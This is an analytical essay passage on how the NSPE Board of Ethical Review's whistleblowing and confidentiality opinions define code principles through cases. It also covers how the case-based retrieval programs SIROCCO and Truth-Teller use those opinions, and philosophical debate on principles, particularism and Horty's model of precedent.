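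Both engineers warned their superiors more than once, were overruled, and ended up on probation with their jobs at risk. Both provisions listed in the earlier opinion, II.1.a and III.2.b, also appear in the later one. II.1.a requires engineers to notify their employer and any other appropriate authority when someone overrules their judgment and life or property is in danger. III.2.b requires them to notify the proper authorities and withdraw when an employer insists on plans that do not meet engineering standards.

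The threat to the water supply in the city engineer's case outweighed all these similarities. The Board held that an engineer who sees a danger to the public has an obligation to report it, whereas the defense engineer had only a right to report. Telling the administrator and some council members was not enough, because the "proper authorities" were probably state officials, and the city engineer knew or should have known that. She also did not withdraw from the project in the Code's sense when she gave up responsibility for the plant.

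The Board admitted that it was hard to say exactly when she should have gone to the state. It suggested that she should have gone once she was reasonably certain that the city would not act and, in her professional judgment, the public was probably in danger. It was sterner with her because she was a public servant, and wrote that her inaction made her look like an "accessory".

Distinguishing a precedent can change what people take it to mean. In 1988 the Board described Case 82-5 as an internal dispute between an employer and an employee that did not directly involve public safety, health or welfare. That description sharpened the contrast with the case it was then deciding, but in 1982 the Board had taken up Case 82-5 because public spending was related to welfare. An engineer who read only the later opinion would probably consider waste of public money a less serious ethical concern than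 the Board did in 1982.

The distinction also depends on how the defense engineer framed his complaint. If the deficient plans had been for the brakes of an army truck, he might have made the same objections to his managers, but the case would look much more like the city engineer's. The facts in the opinion don't include what the subcontractor was making.

### Defining a principle by its instances

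McLaren and Ashley got the idea behind SIROCCO from opinions like these. After studying hundreds of professional ethics opinions, they proposed in *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases* (2000) that the explanations gradually define the Code's principles extensionally, by accumulating instances where each principle does or does not apply.

The two whistleblowing opinions show how such a definition grows:

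| Term | Facts | Does the term apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Endangering public health, safety and welfare | Contamination of a city's water supply | Yes |
| Endangering public health, safety and welfare | Unsatisfactory plans and wasted defense money | No |
| Proper authorities | A city administrator and council members who have failed to act | No |
| Proper authorities | The state water pollution authority | Probably |
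| Withdrawing from a project | Giving up responsibility for a plant while remaining city engineer and advising the technician who runs it | No |

An engineer who knew only the Code could easily think the city council was a proper authority. After reading Case 88-6, she would know that it may not be, at least when it has already ignored the danger. She would still have to judge whether the same applies to, say, a university's governing board that has ignored a warning about a cracked beam.

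Most of this information is in the discussion. The conclusion of Case 88-6 is only that Engineer A did not fulfil her obligations by informing the administrator and certain council members, and it doesn't mention the state. A collection of only facts and verdicts would therefore record that she failed but not what she should have done.

A list of cited provisions loses information too. Case 88-6 cites the duty to be a faithful agent and the duty to protect the public, but the list doesn't show that the second overrode the first. Subject headings are even coarser. In an older copy of NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases*, the heading "Duty to the Public" covers opinions on lawn irrigation, the siting of a truck stop and an impaired engineer, among many others. Such headings are fine for browsing, but an engineer with a specific problem would have to read many opinions to find the few that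 matter.

The Board may be following the ordinary rule that engineers must report dangers to the public and may report other serious problems. Both decisions fit that rule, and the Code already contains much of it. But the Board needed the facts of each case to decide what "danger" and "report" covered. The hypothesis therefore seems easier to defend if it means that cases fill in the terms of existing principles than if it means that principles consist only of their instances.

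### How the Board connects principles to facts

McLaren and Ashley call the result operationalization, meaning that an explanation links an abstract principle to the particular facts that made it apply. The Board's whistleblowing opinions, and later ones that cite them, contain several ways of doing this:

- The Board decides whether specific facts satisfy a term in the Code, as when it counted contaminated water as a danger to the public.
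- It adds a condition for when a duty begins. The city engineer had to go to the state once she was reasonably certain that the city would do nothing and she judged danger to be probable.
- It ranks principles that conflict. In one later opinion, NSPE quotes an earlier ruling that public health and safety take precedence over a client's confidential information.
- It interprets one provision with the help of another. The same ruling links the provision on confidentiality to II.1.a, on protecting the public.
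- It reduces a precedent to a brief statement of what it decided. In NSPE's *Duty of Government Engineer*, the defense engineer's whole dispute becomes a report of excessive costs and delays, followed by the Board's conclusion about rights and obligations.
- It separates a new case from a precedent by naming the fact that differs, which is how public danger came to divide the city engineer from the defense engineer.
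- It cites several precedents together for one point. Cases 65-12 and 82-5 both appear in the 1988 opinion as evidence that engineers who blow the whistle often lose their jobs.

Some of these links apply to more cases than others. A ruling that safety outranks confidentiality applies to any number of future cases, including ones unrelated to sewage or defense contracts. But a ruling on contaminated water helps mainly with other cases of contaminated water, unless someone can explain why a new danger is similar.

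The closest precedents sometimes don't address the point in dispute. In another opinion, an engineer calls a hotline to report that his employer is apparently violating a licensing agreement. NSPE considered the earlier whistleblowing cases "probably most analogous" and reviewed Case 82-5 first. But the question this time was whether the engineer should have talked to his employer before calling. The defense engineer in Case 82-5 had already argued with his managers in several memoranda, so the Board didn't have to decide whether he could skip that step. Case 82-5 is still worth reading because it shows that an engineer can have a right to report something that isn't dangerous.

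### Testing the relationship between principles and cases

Theorists in ethics and law commonly describe the relationship between principles and cases as dialectical, meaning that people use principles to decide cases, and the decisions then affect how they understand the principles. In the city engineer's case, for example, the Board used the words "proper authorities" to judge what she did, and its judgment made the meaning of those words more specific for later engineers.

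In *Capturing the Dialectic between Principles and Cases*, published in the law journal *Jurimetrics*, Ashley (2004) reports an attempt to confirm the relationship empirically. He hypothesized that the Board's explanations elaborate on what the Code's principles and the past cases mean and when they apply, and that a computer could represent these elaborations and use them to find relevant material for new problems.

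The test used a program that retrieves code provisions and past cases from a database. Ashley found that the program was better at picking out those relevant to a new problem when it had the operationalization information. He concluded that the dialectical relationship exists and that a program can use it.

The improvement in retrieval is good evidence for the second hypothesis, which predicts it. It also gives some support to the first, because the Board's explanations would be unlikely to help a program find the right provisions if they added nothing to the wording of the Code.

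But the improvement may also come from boards repeating themselves. In a later opinion on the ethical obligations of a member of the US military, NSPE restates the passage from Case 82-5 about personal conscience almost word for word before turning to the new facts. Such repetition makes the Board's citations easier to predict, whether or not each citation adds to the meaning of a principle.

The experiment is weaker evidence that principles guide the Board's decisions. An opinion contains the reasons the Board chose to publish, and its members might have first agreed that the city engineer should have called the state, and only then looked up the provision that required it. Jonsen and Toulmin's commissioners seem to have worked in roughly that order. A retrieval program would find the same provision whether the members consulted it before or after they agreed.

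## How does SIROCCO retrieve principles and precedents, and did it work?

SIROCCO, the program in Ashley's test, stands for System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and COdes. *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* (McLaren and Ashley, 1999) presents it as a tool for engineers and students analysing a new ethics case. The user describes the case in a restricted language. SIROCCO then uses the Board's explanations of similar past cases to suggest which code provisions and opinions to read. It also points out provisions that may conflict, but gives no verdict.

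Case 90-5, which NSPE publishes with the Board's full discussion, is a good example of this. The tenants of an apartment building are suing the owner to make him repair defects that affect their use of the building. The owner's attorney hires Engineer A to inspect the building and testify for the owner. Engineer A finds serious structural defects that the suit doesn't mention, and believes they are an immediate threat to the tenants' safety. He tells the attorney, who replies that he must keep the information confidential because it is part of a lawsuit. Engineer A complies. The question is whether it was ethical for him to conceal the danger, given that the attorney had told him he was legally bound to.

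### Turning a story into a list of facts

SIROCCO cannot read that paragraph. Somebody first has to rewrite it as a list of simple facts in the order in which they happened, using a fixed vocabulary. A simplified version might look like this:

| Order | Fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | Tenants sue the owner of a building |
| 2 | The owner's attorney hires Engineer A |
| 3 | Engineer A inspects the building |
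| 4 | Engineer A discovers a danger to safety |
| 5 | Engineer A reports his findings to the attorney |
| 6 | The attorney tells Engineer A to keep them confidential |
| 7 | Engineer A keeps silent |

The ethical question is about line 7, and the other lines are the circumstances that bear on it.

Truth-Teller's descriptions contain reasons for and against each action, so whoever writes them has already done some of the ethical thinking. This list contains only events. It doesn't mention fairness or loyalty, and nobody has to decide in advance that the tenants have a right to know. SIROCCO gets the ethical content from the Board's opinions instead.

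The order of events can matter as much as the events themselves, so an unordered list of facts can leave out something important. NSPE's *Duty To Report Safety Violations* (1989), Case 89-7, is also about an engineer who inspects an occupied apartment building and finds deficiencies. But that engineer agreed before the inspection to keep his report confidential, while the engineer in Case 90-5 received his instruction after he had reported the danger. Someone might think that a promise made in advance binds an engineer more tightly than an order given after the danger is known. Provision II.1.a also applies when somebody overrules an engineer's judgment, which can't happen before the engineer has made one.

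McLaren and Ashley designed their "limited but expressive" language to cover a wide range of ethics cases, but encoding a case in it can lose important details. Line 4 records that Engineer A discovers a danger, while in the Board's statement of the facts he only *believes* that the defects are an immediate threat. An engineer with a strong suspicion and one who has measured a failing beam might get the same line. The list also has no entry for the tenants' ignorance of the structural defects, which is a large part of why Engineer A's silence is so troubling. The encoder could add a line for it, but would have to notice that it matters.

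Differences in what encoders notice are a serious problem for a program that works by matching. If one person writes that an engineer "reports a danger" and another writes that he "recommends a safety measure", the program may miss that the two engineers did much the same thing. McLaren and Ashley therefore built a web tool for entering cases, meant to bring some consistency to the encodings. A shared vocabulary helps encoders choose the same words, but it helps less with choosing the same facts, since two careful people may still disagree about whether the tenants' ignorance belongs in the list.

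Encoding one of the Board's cases is also easier than encoding a real problem. The Board has reduced the events in Case 90-5 to a short paragraph in which nearly every sentence is relevant to the question. An engineer with the same problem at work would have a contract, several weeks of emails and an inspection report. She would have to decide which of a hundred facts to enter, and she would need SIROCCO less if she already knew which ones mattered ethically.

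### Finding cases with similar facts

SIROCCO searches its collection in two stages. It first makes a quick pass over the kinds of facts each case contains, ignoring how they fit together. It then compares the structure of the cases in more detail. Programs that look for analogies often split the work this way because detailed comparison is slow and most of the collection is irrelevant to any given problem.

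One simple way to do a surface pass is to count how often each kind of fact occurs in each case. If $n_f(c)$ is the number of times that a fact of kind $f$ occurs in case $c$, the similarity between a new case $t$ and a past case $p$ is

$$s(t,p) = \sum_f n_f(t)\, n_f(p).$$

When no kind of fact occurs more than once in a case, this is just the number of kinds that the two cases share.

Three earlier cases show the uses and limits of such a count. Case 89-7 is the one about the apartment building, described above. The other two are the precedents the Board discusses in its opinion on Case 90-5. In Case 84-5, an engineer recommended that his client hire a full-time representative for the construction site, because carrying out the design could be dangerous. The client said this would cost too much, and the engineer went ahead without one. In Case 82-2, an engineer inspected a house for a prospective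 buyer, found only minor problems, and sent a copy of his report to the real estate firm handling the sale. The buyer objected that this weakened his bargaining position.

| Kind of fact in Case 90-5 | 84-5 (site representative) | 82-2 (house inspection) | 89-7 (apartment building) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A client or his agent hires the engineer | yes | yes | yes |
| The engineer inspects a building | no | yes | yes |
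| The engineer identifies a safety problem | yes | no | yes |
| The engineer reports findings to the client | no | yes | yes |
| The client asks for confidentiality | no | no | yes |
| **Shared** | **2** | **3** | **5** |

On this rough count, Case 89-7 is clearly the closest. The house inspection case scores higher than the site representative case, three to two, mainly because it also involves a building inspection. But the site representative case is probably more useful to Engineer A, since it concerns an engineer who gave way to a client when people's safety was at stake. In the house inspection case, nobody was in danger, and the Board found that the engineer was wrong to *disclose* information.

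The count also depends heavily on how the encoder describes a case. If the encoder had treated the recommendation in Case 84-5 as a report of findings to the client, which would have been reasonable, the two cases would have tied. For this reason, McLaren and Ashley tested the first stage of retrieval by itself, and part of that experiment measured how much small changes in a case's description affected it. The program should ignore a difference between two ways of describing the same recommendation, but changing "serious structural defects" to "peeling paint" should change the results a good deal, even though it also alters only a few words.

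### Matching the structure

The second stage uses structural mapping, which pairs the people and events of one case with those of another so that the relationships between them correspond. The pairing has to be consistent. If the attorney in Case 90-5 corresponds to the client in Case 84-5 when he hires the engineer, he must also correspond to the client when he rejects the engineer's concern. The events should also occur in the same order.

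Case 84-5 does better on this test than on the surface count:

| Case 90-5 | Case 84-5 |
|---|---|
| Engineer A discovers that a building is unsafe | Engineer A recognises that construction will be dangerous |
| He reports this to the attorney | He recommends a safety measure to the client |
| The attorney tells him to keep quiet | The client refuses to pay for it |
| He keeps quiet | He carries on with the project |

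In both cases an engineer identifies a danger, raises it with the person who hired him, meets resistance and gives in. The cases match only at this fairly general level, since refusing to pay for a site representative differs from ordering someone to keep a secret. A program that required identical facts would miss the match, but one that accepted very general matches would find them everywhere, a problem the ethicists noticed in Truth-Teller.

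The house inspection in Case 82-2 matches Engineer A's case for the first few steps. In both, an engineer accepts a job, inspects a building and reports to his client. The engineer in Case 82-2 then gives the information to an outsider, whereas Engineer A withholds it. Case 82-2 is therefore a poor overall match, but it is still worth keeping because it helps Engineer A work out how much weight the attorney's instruction deserves. The Board held there that the client's right to confidentiality came first, even though the engineer seemed to have meant no harm. Case 84-5 cannot help with this question, because nobody in it asked for confidentiality.

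An engineer may therefore need several precedents that each resemble a different part of the problem, rather than just the closest case. Common-law judges also use precedents this way, and the approach suits the Board's opinions, which often apply several provisions to different facts of the same case.

### From facts to code provisions

A program that listed every provision the Board cited in similar cases would make many irrelevant suggestions. For example, the Board might cite one provision on public safety and another on gifts in an opinion about an engineer who concealed a cracked foundation and also accepted a holiday from a contractor. If a new case resembled only the part about the foundation, the program would still suggest both provisions, although the one on gifts would have no bearing on the case.

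SIROCCO avoids this by using operationalizations, the links that the Board's explanations make between a principle and particular facts. In the imaginary opinion, the safety provision would be linked to the foundation and the gift provision to the holiday. The program can then suggest a provision when the new case matches the facts that made that provision apply, even if the rest of the old case differs. The Board's citations of earlier cases can work the same way, because the reasons for them also depend on particular facts.

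The Board's explanation of Case 84-5 links provision II.1.a to an engineer who drops a safety recommendation because his client objects to the cost. The attorney's objection in Engineer A's case, Case 90-5, isn't about money, but the other facts are similar enough to make the provision worth considering. Case 82-2 connects the client's right to confidentiality with sending a report to an outsider without permission. Provision II.1.c covers this kind of disclosure, which Engineer A would be making if he told the tenants.

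The opinion on Case 90-5 then creates new links for later cases. Provision II.1.a names only the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate", but the Board concluded that Engineer A should have told the tenants as well as the public authorities. Tenants are not an authority in the ordinary sense, so someone who read only the provision might not guess that Engineer A had to tell them. Someone encoding the opinion could record that a danger to a building's residents created a duty to warn them directly. If an engineer later found a dangerous fault in an occupied dormitory, the program could use that link to suggest Case 90-5, even if no lawsuit or attorney were involved.

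### What is left for the engineer to decide

A very good set of suggestions for Case 90-5 would include the provisions and precedents that the Board used (provisions II.1.a and II.1.c, and Cases 84-5 and 82-2) and a warning that the duty to protect the public may conflict with the duty of confidentiality. Engineer A would still not know whether to tell the tenants, because one precedent favours protecting the public and the other favours keeping the client's information private.

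The Board resolved the conflict mainly through the wording of II.1.c. That provision forbids an engineer to reveal a client's information without consent, "except as authorized or required by law or this Code". The Board held that when public health and safety are in danger, an engineer has a right and a responsibility to tell the proper people. The exception therefore applied to Engineer A because the tenants were in danger, and it was unethical for him to say nothing to them or to the authorities.

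This seems right, but the Board's treatment of Case 82-2 is less convincing. The Board distinguished that case on the ground that the owner and his attorney in Case 90-5 had no conflict of interest over the information. That is true, since the attorney was working for the owner, but nobody was proposing to keep the information from either of them. The tenants needed it, and they were suing the owner. Their interests conflicted with his more sharply than a house buyer's conflict with a seller's. The Board could have distinguished the precedent solely on the obvious ground that the house needed a few minor repairs, while the apartment building might have hurt someone.

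The Board also didn't examine the attorney's claim that Engineer A was legally bound to keep quiet. It suggested that state rules of professional conduct might require him to speak, but didn't ask whether any rule about evidence in lawsuits required him to be silent. An engineer in this position should probably ask a lawyer who doesn't work for the owner.

A list of relevant material lets a careful reader discover problems like these. If SIROCCO had given only the conclusion that Engineer A must tell the tenants, the reader would have had the right answer but might never have read Case 82-2 or noticed how weakly the Board distinguished it. But a reader needs to understand a lot to use the list well. A student who doesn't see why the confidentiality provision has an exception could read all four items and conclude that the attorney was right.

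### Knowing when to give no advice

A program that looks for the most similar case will always find one, even if the match is poor. If an engineer asks whether she may coach her daughter's soccer team against a team sponsored by her client, the nearest opinion might concern an engineer who served on a city council while his firm worked for the city. Both cases involve two roles and a possible conflict of interest, but studying the city council opinion would waste her time.

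McLaren and Ashley (2001), in *Helping a CBR Program Know What It Knows*, concluded from their experiments that SIROCCO should sometimes report that it lacks the knowledge to make a suggestion. They added three metarules, which are rules for when to trust the program's own matching results. Each uses more detailed knowledge of the matching algorithm than the one before. In their experiments, the metarules improved SIROCCO's overall performance in giving advice.

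When the program declines to answer, it loses any good suggestions it would have made along with the bad ones. It could avoid all bad advice by never giving any, so the improvement in overall performance is more informative than a reduction in errors would have been, although the benefit of declining depends on how it is scored. Users might also weigh irrelevant suggestions against missed ones differently from the experimenters. Reading an irrelevant opinion takes ten minutes, while missing a duty to report a dangerous building could lead to deaths, so an engineer might reasonably prefer a program that makes too many suggestions.

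The metarules concern how well the cases match, not how difficult the ethical question is. A new problem could match several past cases almost perfectly and still be hard, because the Board's decisions in those cases conflict or were poorly argued. SIROCCO's confidence in its suggestions would then be justified, but the engineer would be wrong to take it as confidence about what she should do.

### Did the Board's explanations help?

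McLaren (2003) reports the main experiments in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*. One is an ablation, which removes one component of a system to see what that component contributes. Like Ashley, McLaren found that SIROCCO did better with the operationalization information than without it.

This is the more persuasive of his two comparisons. If SIROCCO had only beaten an unrelated program, the reason might have been its case language, its matching algorithm or careful encoding of the cases. Comparing it with a reduced version of itself makes these explanations much less likely.

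However, the ablation removed all the operationalization information at once. The Board connects principles to facts in several ways, such as ranking one provision above another or citing a group of precedents for one point. Some of these probably help much more than others, but the ablation cannot show which are worth encoding. SIROCCO could also outperform the reduced version and still miss too many important provisions for an engineer to rely on it.

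McLaren also compared SIROCCO with a full-text retrieval program, which searches the text of the opinions without using the links between principles and facts. SIROCCO did better, and he attributes this partly to its extensionally defined principles and its case citations.

Case 90-5 suggests why a text search would struggle. Its description is full of words like "tenants", "apartment", "attorney" and "inspect". Case 82-2 shares some of this vocabulary because it is also about inspecting a home, but Case 84-5 is about staffing a construction project. Cases 90-5 and 84-5 resemble each other in what the engineers did when their clients objected, which the two descriptions can express in mostly different words.

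The comparison is somewhat unequal because a person had read, interpreted and rewritten SIROCCO's cases in a special language, while the full-text program received ordinary prose that needed almost no preparation. SIROCCO's advantage therefore comes partly from that human work, and a professional society would have to decide whether better retrieval was worth paying someone to encode every opinion. Text retrieval has also improved a great deal since 2003, but structured descriptions may still have an advantage. *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* reports a similar result against a newer method that compares passages by meaning.

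### Using the Board as the answer key

To score a retrieval program, an experimenter needs to know which provisions and cases are relevant. The Board's citations are the natural standard because they come from experts, they are already published, and the Board chose them without knowing that anyone would use them to test a program.

But the Board doesn't cite everything relevant. Its opinion on Case 90-5 cites Cases 84-5 and 82-2 but never mentions Case 89-7, which the Board had decided only a year earlier and which also concerned a confidential report on an occupied apartment building. If a program suggested Cases 84-5 and 89-7 to Engineer A, its recall (the share of the cited precedents that it found) would be 50 percent. Its precision (the share of its suggestions that the Board cited) would also be 50 percent, because Case 89-7 would count as wrong. Yet Case 89-7 is arguably the most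 useful precedent that Engineer A could read. A program that suggested only Case 84-5 would have the same recall and perfect precision.

Gaps like this make the absolute scores hard to interpret, but they affect the ablation less, because both versions of SIROCCO are scored against the same incomplete answer key. They would distort the comparison only if the operationalization information made the program better or worse at finding the cases the Board had overlooked. That could happen if the stored links reproduce the Board's habit of repeating itself. In a stronger test, several engineers who had not seen the Board's opinion would judge each suggestion.

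There is also a risk that the encoded test cases contain hints of the Board's answers. If the person who encodes a case has read the Board's discussion, she may include the facts that the Board found important and leave out the rest. In Case 90-5, she would be more likely to record exactly when the attorney asked for confidentiality if she knew that the Board would cite the confidentiality provision. Encoding only the statement of facts, before reading further, would reduce this risk but not eliminate it, because the Board wrote the statement of facts too.

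A program can also agree with the Board about what is relevant without being right about what to do. Suppose the Board had instead held in Case 90-5 that Engineer A was right to obey the attorney. It would still have had to discuss the duty to protect the public, the duty of confidentiality, the engineer who gave way over the site representative and the engineer who sent his report to the real estate firm. Its citations could have been the same, in which case SIROCCO's score would have been the same too.

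## Do these programs really do without principles?

Truth-Teller and SIROCCO do without principles in two senses. They never induce a principle from their cases, and they don't decide by deduction from principles. But it isn't true that they contain no principles, since half of what SIROCCO retrieves is code provisions, which are numbered principles. The programs can seem to reject principles because they compare cases without ever stating a general rule, and because they draw on a tradition whose modern revival began with commissioners who agreed about cases while disagreeing about principles.

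### What the programs contain, learn and deduce

Truth-Teller contains principles written in English. McLaren and Ashley count a reason as principled if the program's description links it to one of these principles. The description links one of Terry's reasons for telling the truth to "The rules of a game should be followed", and the other to a principle about being especially truthful when a child may learn honesty from it.

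The program also contains ethical generalizations that don't appear on its list of principles. The rule for comparing reasons treats an altruistic reason as stronger than an otherwise equal selfish one, whatever the case is about. This is a moral claim that some people would dispute, and a user who reads only the printed comparison could easily miss it.

SIROCCO depends on principles even more, because it indexes its cases by code provision. Without the Code, the program could still detect that Engineer A's apartment building resembles the construction site in Case 84-5, but it would have no provision to suggest.

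McLaren and Ashley never claimed that their programs do without principles. They wanted a program that combined abstract knowledge of reasons and principles with the details of a case, and compared cases to decide whether a principle applies more strongly in one than in another. Casuists also accept a role for principles. In Jonsen's *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*, judgment rests "not merely" on applying a theory or principle, but also on the circumstances, the maxims that bear on them, and comparison with other cases.

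The claim that these programs do not induce principles from cases is correct. Truth-Teller learns nothing from comparing Victor's case with Terry's, and a thousand comparisons would not change how it treats the next pair. SIROCCO's collection can grow, but each new opinion becomes another case with its own links, and no learned rule replaces the old cases. People did some generalizing for the programs. McLaren and Ashley repeatedly revised and evaluated Truth-Teller, and they put whatever they learned about dilemmas in general into rules they wrote by hand.

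The claim about deduction holds, with a qualification. Once Victor's and Terry's reasons are labelled, it follows logically that Victor's reason of fairness is stronger. The program doesn't deduce a verdict from this, but it never gives verdicts at all. Victor has to reach one, and it is less clear that he can do so from comparisons alone.

### Does a similarity presuppose a rule?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, two of the main problems in the field are determining when cases count as similar and explaining why an earlier decision should affect a later one. One answer to both is that there must be a rule in the background.

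The argument that comparing cases depends on principles starts from the fact that any two cases are alike in countless ways and different in countless others. Suppose an engineer finds a dangerous fault in a dormitory and reasons that she should warn the students, because Engineer A should have warned the tenants. She has picked out the danger to the people inside and ignored the color of the buildings and the day of the week. If that danger is why the two cases should have the same answer, then a third case with the same danger should have it too, unless something else about it matters. So she seems to be relying on a rule, roughly "warn people whose building is dangerous". Comparing the cases may have helped her find the rule, but on this argument the rule is what justifies her conclusion.

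This is a good argument for consistency. Someone who says that danger settled one case and then ignores the same danger in another owes an explanation. The argument is weaker as a case for rules, because of the words "unless something else about it matters". Nobody can apply a rule with that clause by deduction alone, since somebody has to judge whether anything else matters in the new case. The engineer has to explain differences when they come up, but she needn't know beforehand what they will be.

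No one is likely to finish the list of exceptions, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) gives two reasons to doubt that a moral theory will ever let people deduce the answer to every concrete case. First, people may reject a theory because of what it implies about particular cases, so the theory remains open to revision. Second, a theory that reflects the complexity of morality will contain elements that conflict in more ways than its priority rules are likely to cover.

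The philosopher Jonathan Dancy goes further. He is the best-known defender of particularism, the view that moral judgments don't depend on general principles. He argues that a fact which favors an action in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. For example, a client's request for confidentiality is normally a reason for an engineer to keep quiet. But if the client wants to keep his tenants from finding out about a cracked beam, the request looks more like a reason to speak, since it shows that he won't warn them himself.

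If Dancy is right, the argument for a background rule fails at the third case, because danger counted in favor of a warning here but may not in every case.

A defender of principles can reply that the request still favors silence, but that the fact that nobody else will warn the tenants separately favors speaking. This reply works well for the cracked beam and probably for many similar examples. However, each new example may require another separate fact, and nobody has a complete list of those either. Neither side can give the engineer a complete rule, so the dispute about whether principles lie behind every judgment makes less practical difference than one might expect.

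It makes more difference to Truth-Teller, whose labels have fixed effects. High trust always counts toward making a reason stronger. Suppose a gang leader who trusts his driver completely asks him where a witness is hiding. Under the printed rule, that trust would give the driver a stronger reason to tell him the truth than he would have to tell a stranger, other things being equal. Most people would give this sort of trust no weight. A programmer could add an exception for criminals, but would then need others, perhaps for spies and abusive husbands.

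Particularism also gives people little method for deciding what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which takes Dancy's arguments seriously, describes a medical researcher who notices that someone is ill and that treating her would divert resources from research that could help future patients. He sees both facts clearly but still has to work out what to do. Comparing cases is an obvious way to do that, if he can tell which similarities matter.

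### Finding out which differences matter

John Arras, a philosopher who wrote about bioethics, doubted that casuistry, which has no moral content of its own, could determine which details belong in the description of a case. In *Getting Down to Cases*, he grants that Jonsen and Toulmin's method has advantages, but finds problems in how it picks out morally significant cases and how it handles indeterminacy and consensus.

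Case 90-5 shows how much can depend on the way a case is described. A tenants' organization might describe it as a case about a landlord hiding a danger from his tenants, which makes the case of the engineer who gave way over site safety look like the natural precedent. A trial lawyer might instead see an expert who owes loyalty to the side that hired him, which suggests the case of the engineer who sent a house buyer's report to the real estate firm. The method works smoothly for people who already agree on the description, but mostly because they agree. Both programs have this problem because they rely on people to encode their cases.

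Arras's criticism seems right about casuistry without any principles, but that is an extreme version. In *Theory and Bioethics*, his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he discusses the problems of "strong casuistry" and then moves toward a "theory modest" bioethics, between grand theory and no theory. Truth-Teller and SIROCCO fit fairly well in that middle position.

The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe a process they call moral consistency reasoning, which partly answers Arras. One of their examples is the case of Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter who collapsed at a family's door while the Nazis were hunting him. The mother felt for him but concluded they had to surrender him, because the Nazis would murder the family if they found out. Her son Marius then asked what she would want another family to do if *he* were in the same position in Oslo.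 The thought of anyone giving up Marius repelled her. She could find no morally relevant difference between the two young men, and the family decided to help Jan.

The process begins with a person's quick, largely emotional reaction to each case. Thinking more slowly, she then notices that the cases look alike although her reactions differ, and proposes a difference between the cases that might explain this. She checks whether that difference affects her reactions, often by imagining another case. If no difference holds up, she revises whichever reaction she finds less defensible.

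Peter Singer's argument about famine has the same structure. Most people think they must save a child drowning in a nearby pond even if it ruins their clothes, but not that they must spend what the clothes cost to save a starving child abroad. Perhaps this is because many other people could help the starving child. Singer tests this explanation by adding bystanders to the pond who do nothing. The duty to rescue the drowning child seems to remain, so the presence of other possible helpers can't explain the difference.

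Nobody had to state a rule about bystanders to make this comparison. The comparison yields a small generalization, that idle bystanders don't cancel a duty to rescue, which applies to one kind of difference. The ethicists who complained that Truth-Teller lacked "what if" questions wanted something like this from the program.

But consistency alone can't determine the answer. Marius's mother could have made her views consistent by deciding that a family in Oslo should surrender him as well. The quick reactions are also unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the order in which people read hypothetical cases affects their judgments, and that even professional philosophers are prone to such lapses. And some dilemmas involve no inconsistency. Sartre described a student in occupied Paris who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French forces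 in England. He could reasonably feel the pull of both, and making his reactions consistent wouldn't settle which to follow.

### How one decision constrains the next

Unlike the commissioners and Marius's mother, courts are bound to respect earlier decisions, and so, more loosely, is the Board of Ethical Review. Horty's *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011) explains precisely how earlier decisions can bind later ones while leaving them some freedom. In his account, each decision ranks the winning reason above the losing ones, and later decisions must be consistent with that ranking.

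Horty writes about courts, but Horty (2025) argues that people reason this way in ordinary life too, for example when two parents agree to respect each other's decisions about their children. The model can therefore be tried on a simplified version of Engineer A's problem, with two reasons for disclosing a danger and two against:

- $f_1$: the building is dangerous to the people who live in it.
- $f_2$: the tenants have asked the engineer directly whether they are safe.
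- $g_1$: the client has told the engineer to keep his findings confidential.
- $g_2$: a judge has ordered the engineer to keep silent.

The precedent contains $f_1$ and $g_1$. The deciding body concluded that the engineer should disclose, and gave the danger as its reason. That decision puts danger above the client's request:

$$\{g_1\} < \{f_1\}.$$

In the first new case, the tenants have also asked whether they are safe, so the facts are $f_1$, $f_2$ and $g_1$. The only available reason for the engineer to keep silent is $g_1$, the client's request. Deciding for silence would mean ranking that request above all the reasons for disclosure, including $f_1$ by itself. That would contradict the precedent, so the engineer must disclose.

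In the second new case, nobody has asked, but a judge has ordered silence. The facts are $f_1$, $g_1$ and $g_2$. The precedent ranks danger above the client's request, but doesn't rank it against a court order. A decision for silence based on the order would add

$$\{f_1\} < \{g_2\},$$

which is consistent with the first ranking. So is a decision for disclosure, which would put danger above the request and the order together. The new case may therefore go either way, and a decision for silence would distinguish the precedent.

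Even here the precedent has some force, because it limits the possible reasons for the decision. The client's request alone can't justify silence, since under the precedent danger outweighs it. The court order must be at least part of the reason, and whether it is the whole reason affects later cases. If it is, an engineer who faces a danger and an order, but no request from a client, must also keep silent. If the request was needed too, that engineer's case is still open.

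More generally, the set of past decisions permits a new decision if adding it doesn't produce a contradiction. Suppose a precedent has the facts $s$ and was decided on the reason $X$. Then for any set $U$ of factors on the winning side that includes $X$, and any set $V$ of losing factors that were present in $s$,

$$V < U.$$

Two decisions contradict each other when one implies $V < U$ and the other implies $U < V$ for the same two sets. Nobody has written down a complete rule about when engineers must disclose, but a few decided cases can settle many others while still leaving many open.

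The model also explains why Cases 90-5 and 82-2 don't contradict each other, although the Board favored disclosure in the first and confidentiality in the second. In Case 90-5, danger outranked the client's request. In Case 82-2, the client's right to confidentiality outranked whatever reason the engineer had for sending the report to the real estate firm. That reason wasn't danger, so an engineer can accept both rankings.

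### Why the stated reason matters

A stricter version of the model leaves out the reasons that courts give. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats this "result model" as a special case of Horty's account, one where the reason includes every factor that favoured the winning side. A precedent then binds only if the new case is at least as strong for that side as the precedent was.

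In Case 88-6, the danger to the public and the city engineer's position as a public servant both favored reporting the overflowing ponds. If the Board's reason included both facts, its decision doesn't bind an engineer in private practice who finds a similar danger. If the reason was danger alone, the decision binds him too, unless he has a stronger reason for silence than she had. Whether a decision binds in a later case can therefore depend on the Board's explanation, not just its verdict. This fits the result of SIROCCO's ablation, although the program doesn't compute whether a precedent is binding.

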